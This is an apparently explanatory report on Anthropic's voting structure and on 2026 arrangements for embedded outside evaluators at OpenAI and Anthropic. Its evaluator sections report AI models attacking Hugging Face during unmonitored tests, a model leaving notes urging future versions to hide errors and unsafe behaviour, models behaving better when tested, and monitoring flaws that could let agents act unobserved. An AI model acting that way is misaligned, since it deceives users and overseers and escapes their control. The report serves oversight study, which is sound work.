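Amazon owns about 11% of Anthropic, and Google's parent Alphabet owns nearly 10%. Their remaining shares are non-voting, so neither can use a stake worth about $150 billion to vote on the company's strategy. This is probably the most reassuring part of the structure for anyone who worried that big technology companies would take Anthropic over.

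The single Class F share always gives the founders 50.1% of the general votes, however many other shares Anthropic issues. If Class A holders have 12 billion votes in total, the Class F share has slightly more than 12 billion.

Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide how the share is used. Besides Dario and Daniela Amodei, the founders are Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan.

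The founders also own ordinary (Class A) shares, so outsiders have less than the remaining 49.9% of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 to 246 million Class A shares for each founder, about 1.7 billion in total. Judging by the listing price, there are around 12 billion Class A shares, so the founders' own probably add about 7 percentage points to their vote. If they vote together, they have about 57%, leaving about 43% for everyone else.

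Anthropic told investors that the founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Still, the arrangement has the advantage of spreading power among seven people, whereas at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone can outvote everyone.

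### Who would win three disputes

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the shareholders' general vote fills the other three, so in practice the founders choose those. How a dispute is resolved depends on which of these groups has to agree.

#### Replacing the chief executive

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei. If they lose confidence in him, however, the four directors they elected can outvote the other three. If one of the four refuses, the vote is four to three in Amodei's favour, but the trustees could then replace that director with someone who agrees with them. The founders can't prevent this with their 50.1%, because the Class F share carries no vote on the trust's directors.

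On paper, then, the trust wins if it is patient and its directors stay united. But Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's appointments. He describes the trust's power as watered down. If the founders can keep one of the trust's choices off the board, the trust can count on only three friendly directors out of seven, which is not a majority.

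The founders also influence who is considered for the board. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to nominate candidates. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't have to follow this rule. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the nominating committee.

The trustees would also have to expect that the founders might object and threaten to leave with much of the staff, putting the four directors under the same pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

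#### A shareholder proposal

Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic publish a full account of every test in which a model attacked a real organisation. Every holder of Class A shares supports it, including three of the founders voting their own shares. The other four founders direct that the Class F share be voted against it, so the proposal loses by 50.1% to 49.9%.

The founders' margin would be wider in practice because many small investors never vote. If only half the Class A shares were voted, all in favour of the proposal, the Class F share would still have about two-thirds of the votes cast. The trust has no vote on general matters, so it couldn't help the proposal pass.

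So the founders win every dispute of this kind. That may be good for safety when investors want quicker profits, the case Anthropic emphasises. But it also protects the founders from shareholders who think the company is being careless, which might well matter to a pension fund with forty years of liabilities.

#### Changing the trust's powers

The last dispute matters most for the trust, because whoever can rewrite the trust's powers can eventually win the other two. Outside investors can't do this alone, because even together they would have a minority of the votes. Under the 2023 design, by contrast, a large majority of the shareholders could make such changes without the trustees.

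Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares vote only on limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust. The founders' 50.1% of general votes is apparently not enough alone, so they would need the employees' support. Stokel-Walker also describes the structure as very hard to change, because several groups have to agree.

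This protects the trust much better from Wall Street than from the people who run Anthropic. The trustees are supposed to restrain the executives if necessary, but the executives, most of them founders, could ask employees to help reduce the trust's powers. They would have a good chance of succeeding, because employees also own shares and know the founders better than they know the trustees.

The rule can also be seen as realistic. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff and executives overruled it without any legal right. Anthropic's version at least requires a vote. If employees trusted the trustees more than the founders, they could refuse their support and the trust would survive. They might do so, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, but nobody knows how they would vote with a lot of money at stake.

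Fried has studied the broader problem with Idan Reiter, a doctoral student. They count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, according to Fortune (2026). The last two both ran into serious trouble. Ben & Jerry's has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the company's political activism. In both cases the guardians had the better legal documents while the other side had the money or the staff, though two cases can't establish much about Anthropic.

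### What trustees could publish

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, call Anthropic's trust genuinely innovative but think effective oversight also needs members from different parts of the world, standards that the company can't change when it finds them inconvenient, and published decisions. They have some interest in promoting their own board's model, since the board has wanted to work with AI companies.

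Their point about publication is still a good one. The public learns whom the trustees appoint, but not what they asked the company about the July incidents or what they thought of dropping the pledge to pause. Some discussions must stay private, such as those about an unfixed security flaw. But a short annual account of the subjects the trustees raised and the answers they received would reveal little to competitors and give people a way to judge the trustees.

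Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He is right that the documents alone can't guarantee good decisions. But so little has been published that outsiders have to judge the trustees' character from their previous careers.

### After the founders

The founders' power is supposed to end once most of them have left, when the Class F share will disappear. Until then, each departure leaves fewer people in control of the share, because only the remaining founders vote. After two departures, three of the other five could direct 50.1% of the company's votes.

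After the share disappears, public shareholders will have the general votes and can elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic will then switch to a staggered board, divided into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. With seven directors, each group would have two or three members, so even a hostile investor who won every vote could not replace a majority at one annual meeting. Most large American companies have moved away from this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands and prefers a board that is difficult to capture.

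Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. He considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its trustees would choose four of the seven directors, and no group of founders could outvote everyone else on general matters. The current trustees will choose the successors who choose those later trustees, so it would be worth adding, well before then, someone who understands alignment research.

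Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. If the share went to someone who did not have to follow the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow provisions on its public benefit purpose, according to The Standard. But different people would choose those directors, and a shareholder would need a stake worth only $2 million to sue them over how they balanced that purpose against other interests.

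## Outside evaluators inside the companies and the White House accord of 2026

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee get most of their information from the companies they oversee. In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to let outsiders examine the companies directly. An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", works inside a company for weeks or months with access to unreleased models and internal material. Embedded evaluators can't stop a release or dismiss an executive, so their usefulness depends on what the company lets them see and what they can tell others.

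### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing embedded evaluators, coordination among AI companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as giving evaluators "employee-like access" to how the companies train, evaluate and deploy their models.

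A safety researcher employed at one of these companies can normally read code, look up old experiments, search colleagues' messages and ask them in person what went wrong. An outsider with the same access could follow up a suspicion without requesting each document.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside testing as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, thinks such tests come too late for some of the worst dangers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. The company's procedures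 may also be a source of danger, for example if its monitoring misses some uses of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the first two points, since OpenAI's models carried it out during internal tests that the company was not monitoring. In another example, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tests only the finished model might never find those notes.

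### Earlier visits to both companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, had already worked inside both companies. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to do something similar at OpenAI. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they too found several new weaknesses, at least one of which could have let AI agents act unobserved. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it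 was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The two nonprofits had agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive information from the summary and could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected more openness in future.

That August, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit also published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident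 or missing key details.

Two people with three weeks and access to the code found flaws that OpenAI had missed, which is good evidence that such access is useful. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that evaluators who have access but too little time end up relying on the kind of technology they came to examine.

### What METR proposed in October

In October METR set out the access it thought an outsider would need to assess whether a developer's AI agents might seriously misbehave. It wanted a broad survey that included the worst plausible outcomes. In a passage Mother Jones quotes, METR said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, and used Hugging Face as its example.

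This is close to what Altman had promised. It would also let evaluators choose where to look, which matters because a company that selects the material may leave out a problem it doesn't know it has.

### The agreements of October and November

In October, Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study AI safety, but OpenAI has given them quite different jobs. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI and the four organisations.

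| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main material available |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records for that run |
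| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents, researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train, and how to correct problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for some results and not others.)

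METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI had already been monitoring its largest training runs, but not the hacking tests behind the July attack, so if a similar agreement had been signed in June, it might never have led METR to those tests. OpenAI and METR also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

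#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must first approve each of them, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can also run some of their own tests.

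Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. This right is useful because a company will find it harder to refuse a reasonable request if it knows people will read about the refusal.

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover a lot. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, although these models are a large part of the reason for letting evaluators in. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, the public would not learn this from the report.

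The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee seems to have little or no staff of its own and will now get a report on OpenAI's tests that the company's managers did not write. The committee will still have to decide what to do with the report, and the public may not hear what it decides.

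#### Staff, time and money

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work there full-time, that comes to about 500 working days. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a combined total of at most 18 working days on site. Critics complain about the limits of Apollo's access, but its pilot is a far bigger effort than that investigation.

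Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR can afford to refuse their money because it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

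OpenAI therefore can't use payments as leverage over either of them. But it can still choose whom to invite next time, and an organisation that needs access to AI companies to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

Goodfire's position is different. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping engineers fix a model is useful, and the refusal suggests some independence, but an organisation that helps correct a model's training is not well placed to judge afterwards whether the training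 was safe.

### Apollo's terms in practice

Apollo will test four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI agree on. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

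Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, explains that assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list tells one of Apollo's assessors in the canteen, "You should know that the monitoring was off for a week in October." The assessor would have to involve OpenAI before asking her for details. OpenAI could then approve her, but she might well say nothing more once she realises that her managers will hear about it.

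Suppose OpenAI does approve her, and she explains what happened. Apollo still can't publish her account unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes the facts independently. Apollo could look for the missing week in the monitoring records. If the records cover the right model and dates, Apollo can report the gap without relying on her. If the records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo will probably have to ask for more access or for OpenAI's confirmation.

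If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader would know that information was missing but might not learn what the engineer had said.

Finally, suppose Apollo finds the gap and describes it in a draft, with a chart of the affected systems. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the chart as confidential, even though it is the evidence for the finding. It can't ask for a removal just because the finding is embarrassing. If the chart is removed, Apollo can tell readers how the missing evidence affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had that summer, which did not let them independently disclose the redactions in their summary.

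The attestation rule has a decent argument for it, since an engineer may misunderstand what she saw, and an assessor who printed every rumour would soon be unreliable. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman partly because of unchecked secondhand claims. But good journalists and auditors handle this problem by seeking a second source, and most don't need permission from the organisation they are investigating to speak to the first one. The requirement to tell OpenAI about unapproved conversations is much harder to defend, because it discourages the employees who have the most to say.

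### The case that OpenAI broke its promise

Few people claim that these terms amount to employee-like access, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

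Staff messages matter for a similar reason. After the Hugging Face attack, an assessor with only models and test results could have worked out what the agents had done. But reading what staff wrote to each other at the time would have helped a great deal in finding out who had noticed the warning signs, whom they told and why nothing happened.

The most important criticism is probably Mowshowitz's, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will study how models behave and how good the tests are, which is valuable scientific work but leaves out much of what went wrong in July.

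Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected, arguing that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. They had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access in his last week. He wrote that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

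The three have a dispute with the company, so their account is not neutral, and they may have broken a reasonable rule. Even if they did, other employees will have noticed what happened to colleagues who talked too freely to outside evaluators, so those approved for interviews may now keep to safe subjects.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes further and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. This standard is a little too strict, because every audit has a scope and a company with dangerous models has to know who is handling them. Independence depends on whether the evaluators can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. Apollo and Transluce apparently can, as long as the evidence is in the material they receive and, in Transluce's case, concerns a released model.

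### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers used.

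Outside evaluation also raises security problems. According to CNA's report, AI companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI included sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods in its published protocols. Attackers also target the evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a separate incident, had searched its systems for weaknesses. It believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

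These are good reasons for escorts, company laptops and limits on copying, but they don't explain why someone working in OpenAI's building on its equipment shouldn't talk to an engineer without the company's involvement. Starting with a pilot is also fair when nobody has done this on such a scale. But OpenAI created the gap between the pledge and the pilot, since Altman could have promised a pilot in September.

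OpenAI and Transluce intend to run another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models. If it goes ahead on those terms, OpenAI's reply that this is a first phase will look much more convincing.

### What evaluators have published so far

Transluce doesn't start until December, and Apollo will be inside OpenAI for four months, so their reports won't appear before 2027. The summary of METR and Redwood's earlier work on OpenAI's monitoring is the closest thing to a published result.

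METR has reviewed parts of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. On 20 October it published a review of the section on misaligned models, and on 5 November it published another on the risks of automating AI research. It had reviewed similar Anthropic reports since October 2025. Reviewers assess the company's argument, and good ones will notice some omissions, but they can't be expected to suspect a test that nobody has mentioned. An embedded evaluator should be able to look for facts that the company left out.

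Outside evaluators had also drawn attention to other risks by then. NPR mentioned a recent report on how Anthropic was using AI to develop its models faster, which had made researchers worry about AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the pledges, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

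Much of this was familiar to some of the signatories. Google already ran internal reviews, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety committees by October. The auditor was the most significant part for those two companies, and both had already promised to let in outsiders.

The accord may nevertheless have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less than Altman had pledged. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it described as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An outsider can assess a safety control without reading anybody's messages. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI is keeping its promise under the accord, but noticed that the company did not mention the more demanding pledge Altman had made on 12 September, the same month as the accord.

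In an earlier essay, Amodei had called for much stronger oversight. He wanted mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the accord, a company can release a model even after a terrible report from its auditor.

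The accord still has some use because it gives employees, investors and journalists a public promise to quote to companies such as Meta and Nvidia. A company that signed it in the White House would also find it awkward to have no auditor at all.

### Who writes the standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which could settle some of the questions that OpenAI calls open. Agreed rules would help because each evaluator now negotiates its own terms, and one that asks for too much may lose the work to another that asks for less.

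However, such a body would already have had plenty to start from. AVERI, led by OpenAI's former policy researcher Miles Brundage, published a framework for auditing AI companies in January 2026. It defined four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and its 47 co-authors included people from Apollo, METR and Transluce. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work. That autumn, Apollo and METR each set out what they needed. OpenAI is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, but the evaluators had told it fairly clearly what a good one would contain.

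Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI proposed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle is that a company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, provided there is a deadline. Without one, a company could delay bad news by repairing the problem slowly.

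A standard should also keep evaluators' tests hidden from the company, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Google DeepMind has worked on this problem, and three of its staff wrote that under one arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research. They thought this would matter most for tests of hacking ability or tests by governments. Secrecy is also a practical concern for embedded evaluators, since Transluce will run some of its own tests on equipment that OpenAI provides.

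If the three companies write the rules themselves, they will be tempted to require only the access they already give. The result would be more credible if evaluators had a real share of the votes and the rules covered interviews, messages and internal-only models, where the November agreements are weakest.

### Audits required by law

Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. The biggest difference from the 2026 arrangements is that a company could not skip an audit because it was busy, had fallen out with its evaluator or disliked the last report. OpenAI can now let the current pilots end and arrange no more, and would face bad publicity at worst.

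Requiring an audit by law doesn't guarantee a good one, though. If companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. An auditor that checks only whether a company followed its published safety policy could also give a clean report to a company with a weak policy. That could happen with the weaker of OpenAI's two safety frameworks.

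But Mowshowitz found that none of OpenAI's four agreements included checking whether the company does what it says. An auditor doing that in June 2026 could have asked which tests OpenAI was monitoring and found that the hacking tests were not among them, without needing to understand the models' reasoning.
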